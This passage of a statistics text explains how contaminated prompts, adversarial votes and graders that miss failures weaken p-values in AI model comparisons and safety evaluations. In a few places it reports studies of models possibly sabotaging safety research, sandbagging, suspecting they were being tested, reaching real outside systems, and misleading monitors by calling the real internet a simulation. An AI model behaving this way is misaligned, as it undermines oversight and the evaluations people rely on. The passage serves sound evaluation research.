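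Suppose that 1,000 answers have the ratings described earlier, with an average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that the null hypothesis is an average of at most 3. The standard deviation is 1.19, so z₀ is 3.97 and the ordinary p-value is about 0.00004. The critical share is 4.4% in the mixture model and 2.2% in the total variation model, compared with 6.7% and 3.4% for A's 560 wins. The critical share is lower for the ratings, even though their ordinary p-value is slightly smaller, because an outlier rated 5 lies 2 points, or 1.67 standard deviations, above the null value, while an outlying win lies only one standard deviation above a win rate of one half.

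Scores that rarely differ between models are even more fragile. On a benchmark with an answer key, two models often get the same questions right. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, only A is right on 110, only B is right on 60, and both are right or both are wrong on the other 830. Scoring these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0 gives an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.41, so z₀ is 3.86. Each percentage point of outliers now removes 0.77 standard errors, and the critical mixture share is 2.9%.

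An analyst who drops the 830 ties can get a misleadingly high critical share. For the remaining 170 questions, on which the models differed, the √n rule gives a critical share of about 17%, or 29 questions. If the audit that supplied ε covered the whole benchmark, the figure to compare with ε is 29 out of 1,000, or 2.9%.

The normal approximation can be poor for small samples or very uneven scores. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it, at the cost of a larger p-value. The inequality states that the average of n independent scores between a and b exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/(b − a)²). If x̄ is the observed average, substituting the worst-case expected value gives

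p_ε ≤ exp(−2n[x̄ − θ₀ − ε(b − θ₀)]²/(b − a)²),

as long as the expression in square brackets is positive. For 560 wins, this bound is 0.0007 with no outliers and 0.086 with ε = 5%, and it reaches 0.05 at a share of 4.3%. For the ratings from 1 to 5 it is 0.06 even without outliers, because the inequality allows for scores that are all at one end of the scale or the other. For wins and losses there is no reason to use it, since the exact binomial calculation is available. Its main use is for a modest number of scores on a scale whose distribution is unknown.

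### Larger samples

Suppose A wins 5,100 of 10,000 prompts. The ordinary statistic is z₀ = 2 and the p-value is 0.023, so A is significantly better at the 0.05 level. The critical mixture share is 0.36% by the √n rule and 0.35% by the exact calculation. About 35 bad prompts in 10,000 are therefore enough to make the result non-significant, and few prompt sets have a smaller share of bad prompts than that.

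The next table varies the number of prompts while keeping the ordinary evidence roughly constant, at z₀ ≈ 3.8. The four results would look about equally convincing from their ordinary p-values alone.

| Prompts | Wins for A | Win rate | Critical share (mixture) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 69 | 69% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 560 | 56% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,190 | 51.9% | 2.1% |
| 100,000 | 50,600 | 50.6% | 0.68% |

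Large samples make small differences significant, and a small difference takes few outliers to explain. Writing p̂ for the observed win rate, z₀ equals √n(2p̂ − 1), so the critical share is

ε* ≈ (2p̂ − 1) − 1.645/√n.

The first term is the winning margin, A's share of wins minus B's. The second is an allowance for chance. If A keeps winning 56% of the time, adding prompts reduces that allowance, and the critical share rises from 6.7% with 1,000 prompts to 9.4% with 4,000 and 10.4% with 10,000. The critical share cannot exceed the 12% margin, which is the identification breakdown point found earlier. With 5,100 wins out of 10,000, the margin is 2%, so the critical share cannot exceed 2% however many prompts are added at the same win rate.

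Yohai and Zamar calculate how a constant share of outliers affects the standard 95% confidence interval for a median, which corresponds to a two-sided sign test. When outliers make up 5% of the mixture, the interval's probability of containing the target median can fall to 91% with 100 observations, 64% with 1,000 and 39% with 2,000. The simulations in *Generalized Wald-type Tests based on Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimators* (2014) show the same pattern in the sign test's false positive rate.

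Allowing for outliers restores the guarantee but limits how much extra data can narrow the interval. In Yohai and Zamar's simulations with clean data from a normal distribution, the ordinary interval shrank from an average length of 0.48 standard deviations with 100 observations to 0.11 with 2,000. An interval that allows for a 5% share of outliers shrank from 0.53 to 0.22, and its length can never fall below about 0.125. They prove that no interval with the same protection has a smaller limiting length on clean data, among intervals that require no assumption about the distribution's shape and whose endpoints converge as data accumulate.

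Statistical theory often avoids this difficulty by assuming that the share of outliers shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so that the bias shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. *Robustification of Elliott's on-line EM algorithm for HMMs* (2013) says this could be read as growing diligence in larger samples, but calls that reading "perhaps overly optimistic". The assumption suits an evaluation whose developers check prompts more carefully as they add more, but not one that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 prompts by running the same script for longer, since the script will presumably produce the same share of broken prompts.

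The rate 1/√n is also the threshold for detecting outliers from the scores. *Consequences of Higher Order Asymptotics for the MSE of M-estimators on Neighborhoods* (2010) considers a test that is given both the clean distribution and the outliers' effect on it. In the limit of large n, even this test can't tell contaminated data from clean data if the share of outliers shrinks faster than 1/√n, but it makes no errors if the share shrinks more slowly. For 1,000 prompts, 1/√n is 3.2%, and by the √n rule a 3.2% share shifts the result by exactly one standard error. Outliers can therefore substantially distort a p-value and still be hard to detect from the scores, even for someone who knows the true win rate.

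A team that has to adopt one of the two models must choose even if the evidence is weak. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, study such choices when the data leave a known amount of bias unresolved. They minimize the worst-case expected regret, which is the expected loss from not having picked the better option. In their simplest example, the estimate has a normal sampling error and a bias of at most k in either direction. Picking whichever option looks better is optimal if k is at most √(π/2), or about 1.25, standard errors. If k is larger, it is better to hedge by randomizing the choice or by giving each option to part of the population.

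For win rates under total variation contamination, k is ε and the standard error is about 0.5/√n. With ε = 1%, the team should simply pick the winner for evaluations of up to about 3,900 prompts, and with ε = 5%, only up to about 160. In larger evaluations, the possible bias is the main source of uncertainty, so the team would do better to spend its time checking prompts than collecting more.

### Outliers that do not all favour A

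The calculations so far assume that A wins every outlying prompt, which may seem too pessimistic. There is no obvious reason why off-topic questions, garbled text and bored raters would favour one model, and if the outliers split evenly, they cause no bias when A and B are equally good. At the other extreme, if B won every outlier in a 5% mixture, the p-value for A's 560 wins would be about 0.00000004.

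An analyst who can defend a limit on A's win rate among the outliers can put it into the formula. If that win rate is at most r, for some r of at least one half, A's expected win rate under the null hypothesis is at most

(1 − ε)/2 + εr = 1/2 + ε(r − 1/2),

so the bias is ε(r − 1/2) instead of ε/2. This is the same as a full worst case with the smaller share ε(2r − 1). With r = 0.75, the effective share is half of ε and the critical share doubles. The corresponding assumption for total variation contamination is that at most three quarters of the altered ratings are false wins for A and the rest are false losses, which also halves the bias.

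| Share of outliers | Mixture, r = 1 | Mixture, r = 0.75 | Total variation, all errors favour A | Total variation, three quarters favour A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.00028 | 0.00015 | 0.00086 | 0.00028 |
| 2% | 0.00086 | 0.00028 | 0.0062 | 0.00086 |
| 5% | 0.014 | 0.0015 | 0.27 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.014 | over 0.99 | 0.27 |
| Critical share | 6.7% | 13.4% | 3.4% | 6.7% |

Reducing r from 1 to 0.75 helps a lot, so it needs a good reason. Yohai and Zamar defend the full worst case by noting that any outliers produce it if they all lie on one side of the target median, however near or far they are. In a comparison of models, an ordinary fault can do this. If B's server times out on 5% of the prompts and the raters see a blank answer, A wins all of those prompts.

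Careless voting and deliberate manipulation call for very different values of r. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated both using 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models. "Apathetic" visitors vote at random, so r is about one half. "Adversarial" visitors identify a target model from its answers and always vote for it, so r is close to 1. When 10% of the votes were adversarial, all three models tested rose by at least four places in the ranking. When 10% were apathetic, two of the three moved by five places, one up and one down, because random votes add noise that can reorder closely ranked models.

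Zhao and colleagues also explain why it is hard to tell from the votes which kind is present. They write that they cannot estimate the share of apathetic voters. A random vote often looks like an honest disagreement, and even four committed students with clear guidelines and unlimited time agreed very little when rating answers to open-ended questions. Someone manipulating the results can hide by choosing prompts on which people are expected to disagree.

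The best justification for a low r is the design of the evaluation. If software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, raters who always click left or click at random will choose A half the time, so r is one half for this kind of carelessness. Random order doesn't protect against raters who skim and pick the longer answer wherever it appears, or against server faults or leaked questions. If the analyst knows that at least 80% of the outliers come from careless clicking and can't rule out that A wins all the others, then r = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A mixture share of 5% then has the same effect as a 1% share in the full worst case, and the p-value is 0.00028.

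Inspecting a random subset of the prompts can also provide an upper limit for r. If the inspectors find 40 outliers and A won 24 of them, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 73%, just low enough to support r = 0.75. That limit is wrong up to 5% of the time, and the analyst has to add this to the test's error rate. An inspection can also show that the assumed r was too low. In the earlier example, A won 45 of the 50 off-topic prompts, or 90%, so r = 0.75 would have been too low for that kind of outlier.

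Verification can reduce ε as well as r. Molinari describes work by several economists that tightens Horowitz and Manski's bounds when researchers can confirm that part of the data is valid, including an application to school test scores that may not be valid for every student. If evaluators have confirmed that 600 of the 1,000 prompts are sound, and at most 5% of the other 400 are outliers, the set contains at most 20 outliers. With blind placement, the worst-case p-value then falls from 0.013 to 0.00078, without any assumption about which model the outliers favour.

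A limit on r has to hold for each outlier regardless of how the others turned out, not just on average. Suppose that 50 prompts share a formatting bug that ruins one model's answers, and that chance determined which model. Each prompt was equally likely to go to A or B before the evaluation, but setting r = 0.5, and so making no correction, would be wrong because all 50 go to the same model. Half the time, that model is A. If the two models are equally good, the probability of 560 or more wins for A is then about half of 0.013, or 0.006, which is about 75 times the ordinary p-value.

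## Testing that a failure rate is below a limit

Many safety evaluations test whether a certain kind of failure is rare enough in a single model. Suppose a model responds to 400 harmful requests and a grader finds no harmful responses. The developers want to conclude that the model's failure rate on the target distribution P is below a limit θ₀ of 1%. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at least 1%, so a type I error means declaring an unsafe model safe.

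If the rate is exactly θ₀, each prompt has a probability of 1 − θ₀ of not producing a failure. The p-value is the probability of no failures in n independent prompts:

p = (1 − θ₀)^n.

For 400 prompts without a failure and a limit of 1%, p is 0.018. The one-sided 95% upper limit for the failure rate is the value of θ₀ at which p equals 0.05, which is 0.75% here. Statisticians approximate this upper limit as 3/n, the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that supporting a limit of 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure, and that seven of eight widely used test suites have that many. A limit of 0.01% takes 29,956 prompts, but the largest of the eight suites has 2,100. By the same reasoning, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that supporting a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion runs.

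### Outliers that dilute the failures

In the comparison of A and B, the most misleading outliers were certain wins for A. Here they are prompts on which the model cannot fail. If a mixture contains a share ε of them, the failure rate in the sample can be as low as (1 − ε)θ₀, and the worst-case p-value is

p_ε = (1 − (1 − ε)θ₀)^n.

For the 400 prompts, p_ε is 0.027 with ε = 10% and 0.060 with ε = 30%. The critical share is 25%, compared with 6.7% for A's 560 wins. The analyst can adjust the upper limit for the failure rate by dividing it by 1 − ε, which raises it from 0.75% to 0.83% when ε = 10%.

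The result is this robust because harmless prompts reduce the expected number of failures only in proportion to their share of the prompts. At a failure rate of 1%, 400 sound prompts produce four failures on average. If 40 of them are harmless instead, the other 360 produce an average of 3.6.

Leaving harmless prompts out of n is better when the analyst can recognize them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested a checking procedure on 271 altered versions of AI agent programs and found that it never accepted a defective one. An early version of the paper used all 271 to calculate an upper limit of 1.4% on the false acceptance rate. But 62 of the alterations had left the program working, so the procedure could not have falsely accepted them. The limit based on the 209 defective programs is 1.8%. The harmless items are 23% of the total, and dividing 1.4% by the remaining 0.77 gives the same result.

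### Outliers that remove the failures

Now suppose that an adversary sees the results and can replace one of the 400 prompts. The adversary will replace a failure if there is one, so a sample with no failures may originally have had one. The worst-case p-value is the probability of at most one failure in a clean sample,

0.99^400 + 400 × 0.01 × 0.99^399 ≈ 0.018 + 0.073 ≈ 0.090.

The replaced prompt is 0.25% of the sample. Dilution would raise the p-value by the same amount only if about 40% of the prompts (160) were harmless.

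Under total variation contamination, an error may depend on the true outcome, so the errors can all fall on failures and record them as passes. This can lower the failure rate in the sample to θ₀ − ε, so the worst-case p-value is (1 − θ₀ + ε)^n when ε is less than θ₀. If ε is θ₀ or more, every failure can be recorded as a pass, so the worst-case p-value is 1 for any number of prompts and no conclusion is possible.

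| What may have happened to the 400 prompts | Worst-case p-value for no failures |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.018 |
| One harmless prompt placed blindly | 0.018 |
| Mixture, ε = 10% | 0.027 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.25% | 0.049 |
| Mixture, ε = 30% | 0.060 |
| One prompt replaced after seeing the results | 0.090 |
| Total variation, ε = 0.5% | 0.13 |
| Two prompts replaced after seeing the results | 0.24 |
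| Total variation, ε = 1% or more | 1 |

The choice of contamination model matters far more for failure rates than for the comparison of A and B. The critical share is 25% under the mixture model and 0.25% under the total variation model. These shares differ by a factor of 1/θ₀, which is 100 here and grows as the limit θ₀ gets stricter. In the comparison of A and B, they differed by a factor of two.

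Total variation with ε = 0.25% changes one prompt in 400 on average, but it does less damage than an adversary who changes exactly one. This is because it changes each prompt independently and, in the worst case, hides each failure with probability 1/4, whereas the adversary hides a failure in every sample that has one.

### Which faults dilute and which select

Off-topic prompts usually dilute the test set. If a script slips requests for cake recipes into a set of harmful requests, it does so regardless of how the model would answer the harmful ones. Deliberate filtering, however, can selectively remove prompts that the model would fail. Kaur's largest suite is a 2,100-question subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test. The subset leaves out items with highly sensitive keywords to accommodate the filters on commercial models. If models do worst on sensitive questions, the removed items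 were the most likely to reveal a failure.

Refusals can shrink the sample or bias it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research when working as research assistants. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work. A model that refuses a task has little chance to sabotage it covertly. If a model refused half of 400 tasks for unrelated reasons and sabotaged none of the rest, only 200 runs would count and the p-value for a limit of 1% would be 0.13. But the two models refused most often when the research had an aim, such as reducing a model's self-preservation, that the testers had chosen to provoke unusual behaviour. The refusals may therefore have removed the runs in which sabotage was most likely.

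A model's suspicion that it is in a test raises the same difficulty. With its reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases. If it behaved well in all of those cases because of the suspicion, and the suspicion had nothing to do with the temptation to sabotage, this would be dilution with ε = 36%, and 400 clean runs would give a p-value of 0.078. If the opportunity for sabotage is itself what makes a scenario look like a test, the suspicion is selective. (Mentioning a test doesn't always change behaviour. Souly and colleagues observed that models often went on to do the task as if it were real.)

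Evaluations can also lose runs to timeouts and crashes. *PACE* (2026), a study of security controls for AI agents, reports these technical failures as a separate rate and moves any result with more than 5% of them out of its main table. That ceiling is sensible for large failure rates, but when the limit is 1%, the lost runs could include several times as many harmful answers as the limit allows. A cautious analyst counts every lost run as a failure. With 400 clean runs, the p-value is then 0.090 if one additional run was lost and 0.62 if four were. Rerunning the lost prompts may not help, because if harmful answers tend to be long and long answers time out, the reruns that finish will mostly be harmless.

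Whole sets of runs may be missing without anyone noticing. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had reached real outside systems during security tests, and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case.

### Failures that the grader misses

Suppose that every prompt is sound, but the grader misses each failure independently with probability μ. The rate of recorded failures is then (1 − μ)θ₀, and the p-value is

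(1 − (1 − μ)θ₀)^n.

This is the formula for dilution with μ in place of ε. A grader that misses 30% of failures has exactly the same effect as a prompt set in which 30% of the prompts are harmless, even though it gets only 0.3% of the scores wrong when the failure rate is 1%. If both faults are present, the failure rate is multiplied by both 1 − ε and 1 − μ. With ε = 10% and μ = 25%, a failure rate of 1% becomes 0.9 × 0.75 × 1% = 0.675%, and the p-value for 400 prompts is 0.067.

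The value of μ must be calculated as a share of failures, not of all answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked an automated judge against human labels on 270 answers and found that it missed 26 harmful ones. The paper reports a "false negative rate" of 9.6%, which is 26 divided by all 270 answers. Its other figures imply that about 195 of the answers were harmful, so μ was about 13%.

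*Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines automated judges of customer-service transactions, points out that if a judge reports a failure rate of 0% and nobody has compared the judge with human labels, the true rate could be anything, because its miss rate is unknown. When the judge reports some failures and raises no false alarms, we can estimate the true rate by dividing the reported rate by 1 − μ, where μ is the miss rate.

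The formula can hold even when the grader's misses follow a pattern. For example, a grader might catch every crude failure and miss every subtle one. If 30% of the model's failures on P are subtle and the prompts are independent, each failure has a 30% chance of being missed, so the formula holds with μ = 30%.

This calculation fails if the grader's accuracy on the model under test is uncertain. For example, a grader might catch every failure of nine models in ten but none of the tenth's, because it cannot interpret that model's style. Averaged over models, μ is 10%, which would suggest a p-value of 0.027. But there is a one-in-ten chance that the model under test is the one the grader cannot interpret, and then no failures would appear at any failure rate. The probability of a clean record is therefore 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 = 0.12, and more prompts could never bring it below 0.1. Beyer and colleagues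 found that disagreement between two common judges varied widely by model and by attack, so a miss rate measured on one model may be wrong for another.

The same cause can produce a failure and keep monitors from detecting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The strength of that evidence depends on how often the monitors miss those behaviours. When Anthropic tested new monitors on three of its security incidents, they missed the one that worried the company most. In its written reasoning, the model had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, which misled the monitors too.

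Reviewing only the flagged answers can remove false alarms from the failure count, but it can't add failures the grader missed. In the sabotage study, a language model flagged a small share of runs, and human reviewers judged all the flagged runs they examined to be false alarms. Estimating the miss rate μ requires giving the grader answers that are known to be failures, preferably from the model under test.

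### One or two observed failures

If x failures appear among n prompts, the p-value is the probability of x or fewer. The worst-case versions follow the same pattern as before:

- For a mixture with share ε, it is P(Bin(n, (1 − ε)θ₀) ≤ x).
- For total variation contamination with ε below θ₀, it is P(Bin(n, θ₀ − ε) ≤ x).
- For m replaced values, it is P(Bin(n, θ₀) ≤ x + m).

With 400 prompts and a limit of 1%, one failure gives an ordinary p-value of 0.090 and two give 0.24. The worst-case p-values are the same when there are no observed failures but an adversary has replaced one or two prompts, respectively, because each replacement could have hidden a failure. The table gives the number of prompts needed for a worst-case p-value below 0.05.

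| Observed failures | No outliers | Mixture, ε = 10% | Mixture, ε = 30% | One replaced prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 332 | 427 | 473 |
| 1 | 473 | 526 | 676 | 628 |
| 2 | 628 | 698 | 898 | 773 |

Dilution multiplies the required number of prompts by about 1/(1 − ε), and each hidden failure adds roughly 150 to 175 more. Of the suites Kaur lists, AdvBench has 520 prompts, HarmBench 400 and StrongREJECT 313. Observing no failures on any one of these suites would support a limit of 1% if neither problem occurred, but only AdvBench is large enough to support that limit if one failure might be hidden.

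As with win rates, these numbers hold only if the evaluators fix n in advance. If they instead pass a model with no failures in 299 prompts, but extend the test to 473 prompts after one failure and pass the model if it has no more, a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

### Reworking a published result

Published safety results often lack the numbers needed to use these formulas. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

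According to the news story *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one evaluation. The result comes from Anthropic's system card for the model, released in November 2025. The next table shows the one-sided 95% upper limit for the model's rate of compliance with such requests, assuming the 150 are independent draws from a wider population.

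| Assumption | Upper limit for the compliance rate |
| --- | --- |
| No outliers and no missed failures | 2.0% |
| Up to 10% of requests not really malicious | 2.2% |
| Up to 30% of requests not really malicious | 2.8% |
| One compliant answer removed or misread | 3.1% |
| Grader misses half of compliant answers | 4.0% |
| Two compliant answers removed or misread | 4.1% |

A refusal rate of 100% is therefore compatible with compliance on one request in 50, even if the evaluation had no faults. The p-value for a limit of 1% is 0.22. For a limit of 2% it is 0.048, but two harmless requests among the 150 would raise it above 0.05. A limit of 3% has an ordinary p-value of 0.010 and a critical mixture share of 34%, so the result would remain significant unless about a third of the requests were harmless. However, a single hidden failure would raise the p-value to 0.058.

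These limits apply only to requests like the 150 tested. The same news story says that the model did worse in safety tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. More generally, Kaur notes that all of a model's failures could occur on requests that the test almost never samples but that users send constantly. A test with no failures therefore sets no limit on the failure rate in use, unless there is separate evidence that the tested requests resemble the real ones.

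## Choosing a test that outliers cannot dominate

When an evaluation counts wins or failures, one outlier prompt can change the count by at most one. Scores such as cost or completion time have no upper limit, so, depending on the test, a single outlier can outweigh all the other prompts combined.

### One extreme score

Suppose A and B complete the same 10 coding tasks. The score for each task is the number of minutes by which A finished sooner, and the sorted scores are

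−4, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14.

The null hypothesis is that A is no faster than B. A paired t-test divides the average score, 6.6, by its standard error, 1.7. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the scores by absolute value and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The only negative score has the third-smallest absolute value, so the sum is 3, which is low enough to be strong evidence that A is faster. A trimmed-mean test drops a fixed share of the scores at each end, here 20%, and averages the rest. Its standard error is calculated by replacing each dropped score with the nearest remaining one, taking the standard deviation, and dividing by 0.6√n. The sign test counts the positive scores, nine out of ten, and ignores their sizes.

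We now add an eleventh task on which one of the models gets stuck in a loop and takes an hour longer than the other. The table gives one-sided p-values.

| Test | 10 tasks | A gets stuck (−60) | B gets stuck (+60) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired t-test | 0.0019 | 0.47 | 0.024 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.0049 | 0.051 | 0.0024 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 0.0059 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| Sign | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.0059 |

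One slow run by A removes the t-test's evidence. A slow run by B also weakens it, even though that run favours A, because the extra score raises the average from 6.6 to 11.5 but triples the standard error. As a single score grows without limit, the t statistic approaches 1 or −1, whatever the other scores are. One extreme score can therefore prevent the t-test from rejecting the null hypothesis but can't make it reject. Three extreme scores in A's favour can, because t then approaches a limit that is at least √3 ≈ 1.73 and is high enough to reject at the 0.05 level with either 10 tasks or 1,000.

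The other three tests would give the same p-values if the loop had lasted ten hours. The Wilcoxon test gives the extra score the highest rank, 11, which is just enough to make the result non-significant. The sign test counts it as one more loss. The trimmed-mean test drops it, and the p-value hardly changes. Even these tests have limited tolerance for outliers. If A got stuck on a twelfth task too, the p-value would be 0.073 for the sign test and 0.062 for the trimmed mean.

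Tests that resist outliers have somewhat less power than the t-test on clean data. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the difference between the models is small, the Wilcoxon test needs about 5% more tasks than the t-test for the same power, and the sign test needs about 57% more.

### Level breakdown and power breakdown

Outliers can make a true null hypothesis look false or a false one look true. Statisticians call the share of outliers needed for the first the level breakdown point and the share needed for the second the power breakdown point. Both depend on the size of the difference in question. Xuming He's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to the theory of statistical breakdown*, therefore studies them as functions. The level breakdown function gives the share of outliers that makes "no difference" look like a difference of a given size. The power breakdown function gives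 the share that makes a real difference of that size look like none. (These are properties of a test in large samples, not of one observed result.)

For the sign test under the mixture model, both breakdown points can be calculated from the win rate w. If A wins every outlier, a share ε of outliers raises a win rate of one half to (1 + ε)/2. This reaches w when ε = 2w − 1, which is the level breakdown point. If A loses every outlier, a true win rate of w falls to (1 − ε)w. This reaches one half when ε = 1 − 1/(2w), which is the power breakdown point. For w = 56%, the level breakdown point is 12% and the power breakdown point is 10.7%.

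The Wilcoxon test is more fragile because it effectively uses pairs of prompts. In a large sample, its statistic depends on the probability v that the average of two randomly chosen scores is positive. An extreme outlier determines the sign of the average in every pair it belongs to, so if 5% of prompts are outliers, they determine the sign in almost 10% of pairs. The level breakdown point is 1 − √(2(1 − v)) and the power breakdown point is 1 − 1/√(2v). The table compares the two tests when the clean scores follow a normal distribution.

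| True difference, in standard deviations | Level: sign | Level: Wilcoxon | Power: sign | Power: Wilcoxon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 (A wins 56%) | 12% | 9% | 11% | 8% |
| 0.5 (A wins 69%) | 38% | 31% | 28% | 19% |
| 1 (A wins 84%) | 68% | 60% | 41% | 26% |
| Very large | 100% | 100% | 50% | 29% |

Yohai and Zamar credit He, Simpson and Portnoy with introducing the power breakdown point in 1990. The three found that the sign test beats the Wilcoxon test on both measures for differences of every size. The t-test has a power breakdown point of zero, because any share of scores, however small, can cancel the average if those scores are extreme enough.

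A test can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Markatou and He (1994), in *Bounded influence and high breakdown point testing procedures in linear models*, studied three kinds of test for regression models, including the drop-in-dispersion test, which compares how widely the data scatter around the model with and without the effect in question. This test had a high level breakdown point but not a high power breakdown point, so outliers could hide a real effect much more easily than they could create a false one. Slight changes to the test statistic fixed this.

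### Correcting the sign test

A high breakdown point limits how far outliers can move a result, but it doesn't make the p-value or confidence interval correct. Yohai and Zamar calculate that with a 10% share of outliers, the probability that the ordinary 95% interval contains the target median can fall to 82% with 100 observations, 11% with 1,000 and 0.6% with 2,000. The drop is much smaller in small samples. With 20 observations and a 5% share of outliers, the probability falls only from 95.9% to 95.4%.

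Their correction uses the same worst-case binomial calculation as the p-value for A's 560 wins. It widens the confidence interval by moving its endpoints further out in the sorted list of scores. With 100 scores, the ordinary 95% interval runs from the 41st smallest score to the 60th, and allowing for 10% outliers moves the endpoints to the 37th and 64th. For a one-sided test on 1,000 prompts at the 0.05 level, allowing for 5% outliers raises the required number of wins from 527 to 552.

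The corrected test still works if the real outliers push against A, up to a limit. In a large sample, a test designed for a share ε rejects when A's win rate in the sample is above (1 + ε)/2. Suppose A's true win rate is w and a real share δ of outliers all go to B. The test then detects A's advantage as long as

(1 − δ)w > (1 + ε)/2.

With ε = 5% and w = 56%, δ must be below 6.25%. As w approaches 100%, the limit on δ approaches (1 − ε)/2, which Yohai and Zamar define as the test's overall power breakdown point. For ε = 5% it is 47.5%. Designing the test for more outliers lowers the share it can tolerate when outliers hide a real difference. If ε is one third or more, a real share of outliers equal to the design share can keep the test from detecting a difference of any size.

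Intervals that assume nothing about the shape of the distribution can be about as short as intervals designed for normal data with outliers. Yohai and Zamar compared the two for 10% outliers and an unlimited sample. Their intervals, which make no assumption about shape, were slightly shorter on clean normal data (0.251 standard deviations against 0.279) and almost the same length under the worst contamination (0.282 against 0.279). They could not derive a similar correction for the signed-rank test. They conjectured that the worst outliers are infinitely large and all on one side, and noted that the method would also require the target distribution to be symmetric.

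### Huber's clipped test

The sign test ignores the size of every score, which may be more cautious than necessary. If the null and alternative hypotheses each specify a full distribution of scores, the most powerful test on clean data uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a score under the alternative divided by its probability under the null. The analyst multiplies the ratios for all the prompts, and a large product favours the alternative. However, a single ratio that is very large or close to zero can dominate the product.

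*A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) derives the test with the best worst-case performance when both distributions may contain outliers. The test clips each observation's likelihood ratio to a fixed range before multiplying the ratios together. For example, if raters choose among four grades, the analyst might assume that outliers make up at most 5% of each distribution.

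| Rating of A | Null | Alternative | Ratio | Worst-case null | Worst-case alternative | Clipped ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much worse | 10% | 2% | 0.20 | 9.5% | 6.9% | 0.73 |
| Slightly worse | 40% | 38% | 0.95 | 38% | 36.1% | 0.95 |
| Slightly better | 40% | 40% | 1.00 | 38% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Much better | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | 14.5% | 19% | 1.31 |

The two worst-case columns form the least favourable pair, the two contaminated distributions that are hardest to tell apart. The most misleading outliers are ratings of "much better" under the null hypothesis and "much worse" under the alternative. Under the null, the outliers raise the probability of "much better" to 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%. Dividing one worst-case column by the other gives the clipped ratios, which differ from the original ratios only at the two extreme grades.

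In general, the upper limit c″ solves

(1 − ε)[P₀(ratio < c″) + P₁(ratio ≥ c″)/c″] = 1,

where P₀ and P₁ are the clean null and alternative distributions. Here this is 0.95(0.9 + 0.2/c″) = 1, so c″ = 1.31. The lower limit c′ solves

(1 − ε)[P₁(ratio > c′) + c′P₀(ratio ≤ c′)] = 1,

which gives 0.73. With more than one extreme grade, the worst outliers are spread among the grades beyond each limit so that all of them end up with the same ratio.

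The proof that clipping is optimal has two steps. First, the clipped test has its highest error rates under the least favourable pair of distributions that the assumed share of outliers allows, so those rates are guaranteed upper limits for every allowed case. Second, the clipped test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test for that pair, so no other test can have a lower rate of one error there without a higher rate of the other, and therefore none can offer a better guarantee.

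The upper limit helps prevent false positives. Under the null hypothesis, outliers that supply extra "much better" ratings raise the average unclipped ratio from 1 to 1.05 per prompt, which makes a large product more likely. Clipping brings the average back down to 1. The lower limit protects power. Without clipping, one "much worse" rating cancels more than two "much better" ratings. If outliers supply extra "much worse" ratings when A really is better, the average logarithm of the unclipped ratio falls from 0.087 to 0.002 per prompt, and the evidence almost stops growing. With clipping, the average under the same outliers is 0.011. On clean data, clipping reduces the average from 0.087 to 0.028, so evidence grows only about a third as fast.

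Many detectors of machine-written text average scores for individual tokens (words or parts of words), and a few human edits can add tokens with extreme scores. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) replaced 20% of machine-written text with human text and compared seven detectors with and without clipping. At a target false positive rate of 5%, clipping raised the average detection rate of all seven. One detector, Binoculars, gained 27 percentage points when the replaced passages were at random places. Gains varied more on a public benchmark with many kinds of edits. One detector gained 30 points on text with changed capitalization, while another had a median gain of only about 4 points across the kinds of edits.

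Li and colleagues also describe conditions under which, as texts grow longer, the power of the unclipped test tends to zero while that of the clipped test tends to one. But clipping can also remove genuine evidence of human authorship. In their analysis, it improves the guaranteed separation between human and machine text if the share of contaminated tokens is larger than the share of clean human tokens that clipping affects.

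### Evidence that stays valid at any stopping time

If evaluators recalculate a fixed-sample p-value after every prompt, with no limit on the number of prompts, they will eventually reject a true null hypothesis. An e-value avoids this. It is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expectation under the null hypothesis is at most 1, so its chance of reaching 20 under that hypothesis is at most 1 in 20. Its reciprocal can therefore serve as a p-value.

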